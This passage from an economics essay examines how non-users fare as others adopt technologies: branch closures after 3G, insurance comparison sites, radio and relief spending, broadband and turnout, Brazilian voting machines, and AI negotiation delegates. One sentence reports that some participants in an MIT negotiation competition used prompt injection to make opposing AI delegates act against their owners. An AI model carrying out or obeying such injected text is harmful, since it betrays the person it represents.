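In the model, much of the older savers' loss came from young borrowers' new preference for digital services. Branches usually both take deposits and make loans, so when they became less valuable for lending, banks closed some that savers still used. When Jiang and colleagues simulated a change that affected deposits but not loans, older savers were no worse off. This effect of borrowers on savers is the same kind of spillover as a longer tribunal queue.

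Branch numbers had not been declining in the three years before a county's 3G coverage jumped. This makes it less likely that branch customers were already becoming worse off, or that phone companies built networks first in places where banking was already changing. Jiang and colleagues also used lightning to check the result. Frequent strikes make mobile networks more expensive to maintain, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy places for reasons that had little to do with banks. They again found that 3G affected both branches and prices.

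The survey results are less direct because they compare age groups rather than users and non-users. In 2019, 21% of people over 45 relied mainly on mobile banking, compared with 58% of those under 45. The older group's average therefore includes some people who benefited, and its non-users may have lost more than that average. The arrival of 3G also accounts for only about 16% of the decline in branches over the period, so many branches would have closed even without it.

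Koont (2023) estimates that customers as a whole still benefited from digital banking, because it lowered banks' mark-ups and they captured most of the resulting gain. But the gain went mostly to wealthier people.

People could lose more when job advertisements or benefit applications move entirely online than when a branch closes. A customer whose branch closes can travel to another one or pay slightly more elsewhere, but someone who can't complete an online-only form gets nothing unless the law requires an office or telephone line to stay open.

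### When comparison sites made insurance cheaper

Term life insurance pays out if the buyer dies within a fixed period. Policies from different companies are much alike, but in the early 1990s few buyers could easily compare prices. From 1996, websites let people enter their age, sex and medical history and see dozens of quotes within seconds, though most still had to buy the policy offline.

Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, combined records of nearly 11,000 life insurance policies sold between 1992 and 1997 with a survey of internet use covering almost 100,000 people. Because they did not know which buyers had looked online, they estimated how fast each group, such as people of a certain age in a certain state, had gone online and tested whether prices fell faster for groups that went online faster.

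When the share of a group using the internet rose by 10 percentage points, the prices the group paid for term life insurance fell by roughly 1.5 to 4.5%. Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the growth of internet use between 1995 and 1997 lowered these prices by 8 to 15% overall, saving buyers of new policies $115 million to $215 million a year.

The study compared each group with itself over time, so a lasting disadvantage such as poor health can't explain the result. A change in health could explain it, but accounting for death rates made little difference. Internet use also had no effect on term life prices before the comparison sites opened, or on the price of whole life insurance, a more complicated product that the sites did not cover. If term life prices had fallen only because internet users were becoming healthier or richer, whole life insurance should have become cheaper for them too.

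Groups that were slow to go online gained less and fell further behind. Between 1992 and 1997, prices for comparable insurance policies fell by about 32% in California, Virginia and Washington, where internet use was highest, and by about 13% in Alabama, Louisiana, Kentucky and Arkansas, where it was lowest.

Online research may also have lowered insurance prices for people who never looked online. Brown and Goolsbee found that when the share of a group's members who had researched insurance online rose by one percentage point, prices for the whole group fell by about 2.5%. If those additional researchers made up 1% of the group's insurance buyers, even giving them all free insurance would lower the average price by only 1%, so other buyers must have saved money too.

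But people who research insurance are more likely than others to buy it. Suppose only a tenth of the group was buying insurance and all the researchers were among them. Each percentage point of the group who did research would then make up 10% of buyers, and if they each saved 25%, that would explain the entire fall even if no one else benefited. Brown and Goolsbee acknowledge this problem and leave the question open. Their study provides strong evidence that the sites lowered prices, but only suggestive evidence that non-users shared in the savings.

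They also found that price differences among similar buyers grew until about 5% of a group had researched insurance online, and then shrank. This pattern explains only a small part of the variation in the data.

Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, describes a standard model that produces the same pattern. Some buyers check every seller and choose the cheapest, while the rest buy from one at random. A high price earns more from the buyers who don't compare, but a low price may win all those who do. Sellers vary their prices because a rival could slightly undercut any fixed price.

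With two sellers, and an item that costs nothing to supply and is worth £100 to every buyer, the average price for people who don't compare is

£100 × (1 − s) ÷ 2s × ln((1 + s) ÷ (1 − s))

where s is the share of buyers who compare, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of buyers who compare | Average price for those who compare | Average price for everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
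| 10% | £87 | £90 | £3 |
| 50% | £45 | £55 | £10 |
| 90% | £9 | £16 | £7 |

Everyone pays £100 if nobody compares, so non-users gain a great deal here when other people do. They are furthest behind when about half of buyers compare. In the insurance data the turning point came much earlier, at 5%, perhaps partly because that figure is a share of everyone in the group, not just people buying insurance.

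Some people can therefore reasonably leave the comparing to others. If comparing took £5 worth of effort, about 95% of buyers in Armstrong's model would do it, and the rest would be about as well off because they would avoid that effort.

### What decides whether non-users gain or lose

Non-users are most likely to gain when the other side can't tell them apart from users. In Armstrong's model, a seller has to offer everyone the low price that attracts people who compare. Banks that relied on branches didn't have to, because customers who wanted a branch identified themselves by choosing such a bank. If a landlord sets one rent for all the similar flats in a building, enough challenges from tenants with AI advisors may lower it for everyone, but a landlord who negotiates with each tenant separately can lower the rent for a tenant with an advisor and keep charging the neighbour more.

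More competition can raise prices for non-users. If half of buyers compare prices and the number of sellers rises from two to four, those who compare pay an average of £35, while the price for the others rises from £55 to £65. With more sellers, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so it has more reason to focus on customers who don't look elsewhere.

The cost of late adoption also depends on whether non-users are subsidising everyone else. Suppose an account costs a bank £50 a year to run, and half its customers pay £40 in charges that a careful customer would avoid. If competition keeps the bank's profit at zero, it sets the basic fee at £30, so careful customers pay £30 and the others pay £70. If an AI advisor then teaches more people to avoid the charges, until only a tenth still pay them, the bank has to raise the fee to £46, and that tenth pay £86. Armstrong calls this a "ripoff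 externality". People who learn to avoid the charges save money, but everyone who was already careful and everyone who never learns pays £16 more.

Trials that gave farmers market prices provide more direct evidence about bargaining. *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and "Bargaining Spillovers"* (Hildebrandt, Nyarko and colleagues, 2015) reports on a randomised trial in Ghana that sent crop prices to some farmers by text message. The researchers found that certain farmers who got no messages benefited substantially, and thought that farmers passing on information could not fully explain this. Traders who aren't sure which farmers know the market price may make better offers to all of them.

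The version published in 2023 is more cautious. Farmers who received the messages got 9% more for their yams in the first year, but the indirect effects in the second year may have been mixed, and the article presents the benefit to other farmers as speculation. The messages did not affect the prices of other crops, for which bargaining was less common.

Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Getting Prices Right* (2009) found that Ugandan farmers who could hear market prices on the radio bargained for higher prices. Their 2012 follow-up suggested that average farm revenue hardly changed once they allowed for market-wide effects, so some of the gain may have come at other farmers' expense.

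When users and non-users sell the same thing, the outcome depends on how much more of it people will buy as it gets cheaper. In the corn example, if each 1% rise in production lowered the price by only 0.5%, farms that switched would eventually make $1,400, more than they started with. The profit of a farm that never switched would still halve, to $500. Late adopters can therefore recover once they switch if demand grows enough as prices fall, but people who never switch remain worse off. Freelance translators who don't use AI could lose income in the same way if their competitors use it to take on more work.

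Finally, other people's use of a technology makes little difference if it gives those people no better alternative. In West Bengal, potato farmers sell to local middlemen because they can't sell directly in wholesale markets. Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues (2016), in *Asymmetric Information and Middleman Margins*, gave wholesale prices to farmers in randomly chosen villages and found almost no effect on their average sales or revenue. The farmers knew how much the middlemen were making but still had nobody else to sell to. A chatbot may likewise tell a tenant that the rent is too high, but knowing this won't lower the rent if the tenant has no tribunal to apply to and no other flat to move to.

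## What late adoption of earlier technologies cost politically

Politicians decide whether tenants have a tribunal to apply to, and they have more reason to help people whose votes they might win or lose. New technologies can change who those people are. In the 1930s, American counties with many radios got more relief money than similar counties with few. In the 1990s, Brazil adopted voting machines that people with little schooling found easier to use than paper ballots, and state governments then spent more on health care. But when broadband spread through England, turnout in local elections fell, so having a new technology doesn't always bring influence.

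Differences in how much groups vote, write or speak up often lead to public decisions that favour some groups over others. However, some studies have found large differences in who took part but none in what they asked for.

### Radio and New Deal relief

Between 1933 and 1935, a New Deal programme under the Federal Emergency Relief Act distributed $3.6 billion to Americans in need. At its peak it reached more than 20 million people, about 16% of the population. The federal government gave the money to the states, and governors divided it among their counties. In *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, Strömberg (1999) tested whether governors gave more to counties where more households had a radio.

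A governor who wanted votes had two reasons to do so. Radio listeners were more likely to hear what he had promised and to know whom to thank for it. They were also more likely to vote, because better-informed people generally are. In Strömberg's model, the votes a politician gains by promising a county a little more money are proportional to

share who hear the promise × share who vote × share who might switch sides × value of the extra money to them

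Politicians shift money towards counties where an extra dollar wins more votes. Extra money matters less to people who already get a lot, so the shift stops once an extra dollar wins the same number of votes everywhere.

The 1930 census recorded how many households had radios, which gave Strömberg data on about 3,000 counties. Radio ownership averaged 26% and ranged from under 1% to 78%, while relief averaged $20 per person and ranged from 12 cents to $165. Comparing the two directly would be misleading, because richer households were more likely to own a radio and richer counties needed less relief. Strömberg therefore compared counties within the same state and adjusted for unemployment, wages, crop values, bank deposits, house prices, race, age, education and other characteristics. Adjusting for income and wealth made the link between radio and relief clearer, whereas we would expect it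 to become less clear if radios were just a sign of wealth.

A county got about 0.62% more relief for every additional percentage point of households with a radio. Higher turnout accounted for 0.07 points of this. The other 0.55 came directly from radio, presumably because more voters knew about the governor's promises. Raising the share of households with a radio by one standard deviation, or 18 percentage points, increased relief by 11%.

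Suppose a state has two counties with equal populations and $20 of relief per person to distribute. If 8% of households have a radio in the first county and 44% in the second, Strömberg's estimate implies that people in the first get about $17.80 each and people in the second about $22.20. Because the budget is fixed, the first county loses money when radio spreads in the second, even if nothing in the first has changed.

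Radio also narrowed an older gap between rural and urban areas. Many rural Americans had no daily newspaper, and Strömberg estimates that radio raised relief to a rural county by 20% relative to an otherwise identical urban one. Counties received about 2% less relief for each additional percentage point of illiteracy. Radio raised turnout more in counties with many illiterate people, but its direct effect on relief was not clearly larger there.

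The evidence is stronger for turnout than for relief, because Strömberg could follow the same counties from 1920 to 1940. Roughly one in ten people who got a radio started to vote. Votes per head rose from 25% to 37% in those years, and he estimates that they would have risen only a third as much without radio.

The relief programme was new, so Strömberg could not check whether counties with many radios had already been getting more of this money. People who cared about politics may have bought more radios and also pressed their governor harder. Another reason for caution is that, in his main estimate, doubling turnout raises relief by only about 13%, and under his model doubling the share of people who hear a promise should have the same effect. For an 18-point increase in radio ownership to raise relief directly by 10%, it would have to increase the number of people who hear the promise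 by about 70%. That is a large increase, though less implausible where there were few newspapers. When he leaves out states with one-sided elections, the required increase is about 35%.

These figures come from the draft, but Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, reports the same main finding.

Governors divided relief between counties, so a poor family without a radio probably did better if its neighbours had radios. Living among people without radios may have disadvantaged a family more than not having one itself.

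### Broadband and local elections in England

Radio brought political news to people who had little of it. Broadband also offered news, but it came with games, films and music, which many people preferred to the local paper. *Internet and Politics* (Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti, 2019) examines local elections in England between 2006 and 2010. The share of British households with broadband rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011.

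Affluent and educated people were more likely both to have broadband and to vote, so a simple comparison would make broadband appear to raise turnout. Gavazza and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in rainfall, much as the study of bank branches used lightning. Rainwater causes faults when it gets into cables and joints. Among wards (the small areas that elect councillors) in the same local authority, an extra millimetre of rain a day in the previous year lowered the share of households with broadband by about 1.7 percentage points.

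This method works only if last year's rain affects turnout solely through broadband. Gavazza and colleagues adjusted for rain on election day and during the campaign. They also looked at elections from 1996 to 2000, before broadband had spread, and found no clear sign that the previous year's rain had affected turnout.

By one estimate, each extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by 0.5%, or about 0.21 percentage points from an average of 43%. This may be an underestimate, since the usual way of converting the study's coefficient gives about 0.3 points.

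Turnout fell most in wards with fewer graduates, younger residents and fewer people in high-status jobs.

| Type of ward | Fall in turnout for each extra point of broadband |
|---|---|
| Fewer graduates | 0.72% |
| More graduates | 0.33% |
| Younger residents | 0.65% |
| Older residents | 0.20% |
| Fewer people of high socio-economic status | 0.61% |
| More people of high socio-economic status | 0.38% |

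The falls in turnout in wards with more graduates and in wards with older residents could be due to chance. The differences between types of ward are also uncertain, especially for socio-economic status. And because the data describe wards, they can't show directly which residents stopped voting. Even in a ward with few graduates, some of the people who stopped may have been graduates.

The most likely explanation is that people followed local politics less. Sales of regional weekly newspapers fell by about 65% between 2001 and 2011, and Gavazza and colleagues found that circulation fell faster where broadband spread, although rain predicts broadband use less well across the large areas that newspapers cover. Few people replaced the local paper with political news online. In a 2007 survey of British internet users, 48% said they went online to play games, 28% to read a newspaper and 11% to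 look up information about a politician. Graduates were four times as likely to look up politicians as people with only secondary education.

Broadband widened the gap between the top two candidates but had no clear effect on any party's share of the vote. It may also have helped parties already in office, perhaps because voters who read less local news know little about challengers.

Local authorities where broadband spread faster also spent and taxed less. An extra percentage point of broadband was associated with 0.26% less spending per person, or about £3 a year, and 0.29% less council tax. Spending on housing and social services, which mainly helps people on low incomes, seemed to fall more than spending on education, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gavazza and colleagues could not use rain here, because bad weather might affect council spending directly. They call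 this evidence suggestive, and it is much weaker than their evidence on turnout.

Places that got broadband late seem to have kept turnout higher for a while, the reverse of what happened with radio. People without broadband may also have lost out if the newspaper they still read shrank or closed when their neighbours stopped buying it, just as people who bank in person lose out when a branch closes because other customers have stopped using it. The broadband case also means that giving people access to a technology may not increase their political influence, since they may use it for something else.

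### Voting machines in Brazil

Until Brazil began using voting machines in state legislative elections in 1998, voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot that carried only written instructions. In São Paulo, 1,265 candidates ran for the state legislature in 1998. According to the 1991 census, 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Election officials threw out many ballots because they were blank or named nobody who was running.

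The new machine had a keypad like a telephone's. A voter typed a number, saw the candidate's name, party and photograph, and then confirmed the choice or started again. If the number matched no candidate, the machine displayed a warning. It also took voters through the day's elections one at a time. Officials had mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, and the machine's chief designer later called the fall in discarded votes a surprise.

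In 1998 there weren't enough voting machines for the whole country, so officials assigned them to the largest municipalities first. In most states, municipalities with more than about 40,500 registered voters used machines and nearly all smaller ones used paper. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) uses this threshold to measure the machines' effects, since a town with 40,600 voters should be much like one with 40,400 except that it votes by machine. Officials announced the cutoff in May 1998 but applied it to 1996 registration figures, so a town could not add voters to qualify.

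At the threshold, the share of votes that counted jumped from about 78% to 90%. Turnout didn't change, so the extra votes came from people who would have gone to the polls anyway. There was no jump in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The effect was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points where illiteracy was low, and left-wing parties seem to have gained most. Fujiwara calls this a "de facto enfranchisement" of less educated people, who had the right to vote but had often failed to cast a valid vote.

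To find out whether these votes changed policy, Fujiwara had to compare states, because the 1998 election was for state and federal offices. Municipalities above the threshold switched to machines in 1998, and the rest switched in 2002. Suppose 80% of voters in one state lived in municipalities above the threshold and 20% did in another. If the machines raised health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after the 1998 election and faster in the second after the 2002 election.

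Fujiwara found this pattern in health spending. He focused on health care because poorer Brazilians rely on the public system, while richer ones often pay for private care. Switching completely from paper to machines raised the share of a state's budget spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. In the example, the state that mostly switched late would therefore have spent about 2 percentage points less of its budget on health during the four years in between.

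Mothers who had not finished primary school also benefited. The share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Mothers with more schooling saw no clear change. Once every state used machines, the states that had adopted them late caught up in health spending, but this came too late for women who had already given birth.

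These estimates come from only 27 states, so they are less certain than those at the threshold, and the one for prenatal visits is particularly imprecise. Something else with the same unusual timing might explain the results, but Fujiwara found no similar pattern in economic growth, in poverty, or in the health budgets of municipal governments, which held their elections in other years. Total state spending didn't clearly rise, and the extra money for health seems to have come mainly from administration. He could not tell whether people lost services as a result.

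The machines may also have changed policy by reducing fraud. Schneider reports in *Free or fair elections?* that they prevented people from adding votes to the tally sheets after polls had closed, so some of the increase in health spending could reflect more honest counting. But Fujiwara found little evidence of fraud, and fraud alone would not obviously explain why the machines had a larger effect where more people were illiterate.

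The voting machine was easy to use, but voters needed to know a candidate's number and depended on others to tell them. *Winners and Losers of the Ballot* found that candidates with a realistic chance of winning gained votes while the others lost them. The paper suggests that strong candidates were better at getting their numbers to voters.

### When participation moved online

The voting machines helped people who had already come to the polls. Moving political activity online is meant to bring in people who wouldn't otherwise take part, but the results have often been disappointing.

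Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2010), in *Weapon of the Strong?*, used a national survey of Americans from August 2008 to compare political activity online and offline. Richer and more educated people were more likely to donate to candidates, contact officials and sign petitions, and the gap was about as large online as offline. The same was true among people with internet access, so lack of access could not explain it. The internet did reduce the gap between younger and older people, largely because young people were more likely to be online. The survey shows that an easier way to contact officials had not removed the class gap, though a single survey can't show what the internet changed.

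Public meetings provide a more direct test. When the pandemic moved local planning meetings in Massachusetts to video, residents could comment on new housing without travelling or giving up a whole evening. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2023) matched speakers with administrative records. They were about as unrepresentative of their towns as those at earlier in-person meetings, and they opposed new housing just as overwhelmingly. The pandemic may have kept away some people who would join a video meeting in normal times, but the result suggests that travel was not the main obstacle. As with planning objections in Britain, neighbours have more reason to take part than people who might live in the new homes.

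The southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul held annual votes, online or in person, in which residents chose priorities for part of the state budget. Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Internet on Participation*, found that online voting raised turnout by 8.2%. Most online voters were new participants rather than people who would have voted anyway. But those who would vote only online were more likely to be young, male, well paid and well educated, so online voting made participation more unequal.

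*Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2017) compared 5.7 million votes cast offline with 1.3 million cast online in 2014. Online and offline voters differed in age, income and education but made much the same policy choices, so adding the online votes had little effect on the result. The comparison leaves out people who didn't vote, who may have wanted something else.

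The Massachusetts meetings and the Brazilian votes both attracted unrepresentative groups. The people who spoke in Massachusetts shared a strong interest in the same outcome, while richer and poorer voters in Rio Grande do Sul apparently agreed about what the state needed most.

### When unequal participation changes decisions

Simple arithmetic shows how much unequal participation can distort what officials hear. Suppose they judge public opinion by the messages they receive, and that within each group, people who write hold the same views as people who don't. Support for a proposal among the messages will then differ from support in the population by

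(users' share of messages − users' share of the population) × (users' support − non-users' support)

If either difference is zero, there is no distortion. In the earlier example, AI users are half the population but send 75% of the messages, so their representation ratio is 1.5.

| Users in favour | Non-users in favour | Population in favour | Messages in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
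| 90% | 60% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 20% | 45% | 57.5% |

The gap in participation is the same in every row. In the first row, the groups agree, so the messages reflect opinion accurately. In the second, the messages exaggerate support for a proposal that most people want anyway. In the third, they make an even split look like a majority, and in the last, they make an unpopular proposal look popular. Unequal participation therefore matters most when groups disagree and opinion is fairly close.

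Non-users can lose out even when they agree with users about policy, because people can want the same thing for different places. Poor Americans in every county wanted relief, but those in counties with few radios got less of it. Residents of both kinds of county might have given similar answers if surveyed about whether the government should spend more on relief. The same could happen with road repairs if everyone wants potholes filled but officials start with the streets whose residents complain most.

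The distortion also matters only if officials act on what they receive. A vote counts by law, so when Brazil's voting machines led to fewer discarded ballots, politicians had a reason to care about the people whose votes now counted. Officials can ignore a comment at a planning meeting, and the study of video meetings measured what people said, not what the boards decided. If the law requires an official to approve every eligible application, one person's tenth letter may delay another person's result but shouldn't change it. Officials have more freedom when they divide a limited budget or choose which problem to deal with first.

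Politicians can favour people who use a technology without hearing from them. Radio listeners mostly just listened, but governors had reason to favour their counties because they expected listeners to notice. If AI advisors help people find out which politician cut a service, users could gain influence over spending without writing letters, so counting letters would miss that influence.

Election results may also fail to show that a party is paying less attention to some of its former supporters, because its share of the vote can stay the same. In England, broadband had no clear effect on the parties' vote shares, but councils may still have spent less on people who had stopped voting.

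AI users and non-users probably want much the same things on many subjects, such as shorter hospital waits, so it may not matter much who writes to officials about them. They are more likely to disagree about services that only one group needs. An office with a staffed counter is worth most to people who don't use AI or the internet, just as bank branches were worth most to customers who didn't bank on their phones. If officials rely on messages when deciding whether to close the office, they may hear least from the people who depend on it.

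## Negotiating with and without AI help

People who depend on that office may still keep it open by negotiating, for instance through a union or residents' group that has something the council wants. AI can help a negotiator prepare, estimate how far the other side will go, choose and word offers, hold out longer and run many talks at once. Researchers have measured these effects mostly in buying and selling, where the price shows who did better. Applying the results to treaties, wages or local budgets takes more guesswork.

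### A precedent from car buying

Around 2000, American car buyers could avoid much of the haggling by using Autobytel.com, which passed their requests to a local dealer, who replied with a price. *Cowboys or Cowards* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2001) found that online buyers paid 1.2% less than offline buyers on average. The estimated saving from using Autobytel rose to about 2.2% after accounting for differences in who used it. Without the site, its users would therefore have paid about 1% more than other buyers, so it seems to have attracted people who were worse at bargaining.

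*Consumer Information and Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2003) compared car prices by race. African-American and Hispanic buyers who shopped offline paid about 2% more than other offline buyers, or $500 on a $25,000 car. Income, education, search costs and other measured differences explained 65% of this gap, leaving about $175 unexplained. Minority buyers who shopped online paid nearly the same as comparable white buyers.

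The car-buying site Autobytel helped only those who used it, and minority buyers who stayed offline still paid more. It may have helped by giving buyers better information, or by giving dealers less chance to judge them in person. An AI advisor can provide information, but a boss can still judge a worker who asks for a raise face to face. AI may also attract different people. Autobytel drew weak bargainers, while AI users are disproportionately educated and well paid.

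### Stronger and weaker models

Autobytel's users still bought from a human dealer, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI delegates handled both sides of every sale. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend, let its Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

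Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Because the assignment was random, differences in results should reflect the model and not the person. Participants learned only afterwards that the models had differed and which market was real. In that market, where everyone had Opus, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods.

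| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 points higher, but possibly due to chance |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, but possibly due to chance |

The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost its users roughly 12 to 13% per deal. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too large, because they come only from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

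People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily arise by chance. The survey was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. But if people can't tell that their delegate is doing badly, they are unlikely to switch to a better one or complain to a regulator.

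These traders were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and one had asked his delegate to make him come across as nice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated tougher negotiations over cars, electronics and homes, using real retail prices. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the seller received 9.5% less on average than when both sides had the strong model. When a weak model bought from a strong one, the buyer paid about 2% more.

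A lower price cuts the seller's profit by a larger percentage than it cuts the price, because the seller's costs stay the same. Someone who bought an item for $80 and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 loses nearly half the profit. The 2% figure may be more relevant to everyday shopping, but people are sellers when they negotiate their pay.

Weak delegates also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in 12% of cases, and overspending was more common when the budget was low. The models in this study are now old, but newer ones still differ in reliability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money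 for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the best.

Liang and Xu's results also complicate the lesson from Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. They show that paying for a company's best model doesn't guarantee a better bargain. Among OpenAI's models, a stronger one got its side a larger share. But when the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Alibaba's kept 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's kept 48%.

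One reason is that models differ in how well they work out the other side's limits and act on them. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated prices with a simulated counterpart without knowing its limits. Twelve reached a deal in more than 93% of cases where one was possible, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. The thirteenth, GPT-4o-mini, got 19%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the way towards its limit with each offer got 39%.

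None of the newer models improved their estimates of the counterpart over ten rounds of talks. All 13 models also did worse when the counterpart's messages revealed something about its attitude, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much. A chatbot's estimate of how low a landlord will go is therefore best treated as a guess.

### Who writes the instructions

Giving everyone the same model would not make them equally good negotiators. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to instruct an AI delegate that would haggle with other participants' delegates over a used Toyota. Everyone wrote instructions for both buying and selling, had the same goal and could test the delegate as often as they liked. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide.

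*Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as much when AI negotiated for people as when they negotiated for themselves. The personal characteristics of the people instructing the AI still explained about 17% of the variation, and using better models made little difference. Imas and his co-authors call skill at instructing AI "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

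Instructions mattered much less in Project Deal. Sellers who told their delegates to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The two experiments are compatible if results depend on the strategy people write rather than the tone they ask for. Project Deal's participants answered Claude's questions in a short interview, which left them less room to write a good or bad strategy. An interview may be a fairer way to set up a delegate than an empty text box.

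High asking prices also fit the findings of *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025). When two copies of a model bargained, the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Opening offers also clustered around round numbers such as 50, whatever the seller's costs.

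Patience may matter even more. In the supply contract negotiations, how patient each delegate was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the surplus split that the experiment's settings produced. Anyone can tell a delegate to be patient, but only people who know that it matters will do so. The instruction also doesn't remove the risk of waiting. A tenant whose lease ends on Friday can tell a delegate to act as if there were no hurry, but will have nowhere to live if the landlord waits until Saturday.

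In an MIT competition, AI delegates held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. MIT Sloan reports that people from over 40 countries wrote the delegates' instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warm delegates, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value. Some participants used prompt injection, which means slipping text into a message to make the other side's AI do something its owner doesn't want. Prompt injection doesn't work on a person negotiating without AI.

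### Facing an AI user without AI

Project Deal and the market simulations show what people lose by having a worse delegate than the other side, but nobody in them negotiated without AI. Researchers have to pair unaided people with AI users to find out how non-users fare. They also have to vary how many people in the same market have AI, from nobody to everyone, to predict what happens as it spreads.

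Project Deal gives a hint about what would happen as stronger models spread. Giving only the seller a stronger model raised the price by $2.68, and giving only the buyer one lowered it by $2.45. If these effects add up, giving both sides the stronger model would raise the price by 23 cents. Most of the price advantage would therefore come at the trading partner's expense and disappear once the partner upgraded too.

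Several studies compare people and AI without having them bargain with each other. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people and pairs of identical AI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The typical human pair settled on $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Two of the four models typically settled on $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the limits.

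Shah and colleagues then gave one side or the other better alternatives and more time, which should have moved the price in that side's favour. But when the models had no background information about the house, GPT-4.1-mini typically settled on $225,000 in each of the six scenarios. A seller with that delegate would have gained nothing from having another buyer waiting. These small models are now outdated, so people who bargain with a current model may face a much more capable opponent.

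Fewer experiments have people bargain against AI. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The AI behaved much like human suppliers, but it bargained reliably only after the researchers told it the lowest profit to accept. In the group bargaining study described earlier, players who appeared to be AI earned about 18% less, which suggests that people can protect themselves to some extent if they know they are bargaining with AI. These studies don't show that an unaided person reliably loses to an AI user, but the evidence is thin and models have improved quickly.

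### Why non-users seemed to gain in one game

*Choose Your Agent* had real people trade coloured chips in groups of three, but gave everyone access to AI help. Each player had different private values for the colours. One player at a time proposed a swap, and the other two decided whether to accept. In each game, all three players had the same kind of help available, an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate, and chose each turn whether to use it.

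In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved about 54% of the largest possible total gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Even the Delegate's effect is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the higher risk of a false positive when testing three kinds of help.

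All three kinds of help ran on the same model, so the difference came from how people used it. People who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the Coach, only about 30% changed their offer. The AI took around ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, so players had to judge its advice in a hurry. The Advisor might do better when people have more time, such as a whole evening to write to a landlord.

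The 21.6% gain for players without AI help is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares people who chose not to use the Delegate for their proposals with players in the earlier experiment. Good bargainers may have been more willing to play by hand, so they might have done well anyway. After the same statistical correction, the gain could also be due to chance. Zhu, Thain and colleagues also doubt the result because AI proposals led to about as many good trades in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games, but non-users in the Advisor games gained nothing. The players also couldn't see who was using AI, and might have been warier if they had known.

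The gain, if real, depends on a game that rewards trades that help both sides. Suppose one player values red chips at 20 cents and green ones at 60 cents, while another values them the other way round. If the first gives the second five reds for five greens, each gains $2, but if they swap only two of each, each gains 80 cents. AI-assisted offers involved about 12 or 13 chips on average, compared with about 10 for offers people made alone. A delegate that proposes larger swaps can therefore earn more for both its owner and whoever accepts.

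David and his landlord argued only over £17.92 a month, so they had nothing to trade. A delegate's skill at finding good trades is useless in such a dispute, and any skill at pushing harder takes money from the other side. David and his landlord could make the dispute more like the chip game by negotiating over other things too. David might accept part of the increase in return for a longer tenancy and a new boiler, if he values these more than they cost the landlord.

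### Diplomats, unions and local groups

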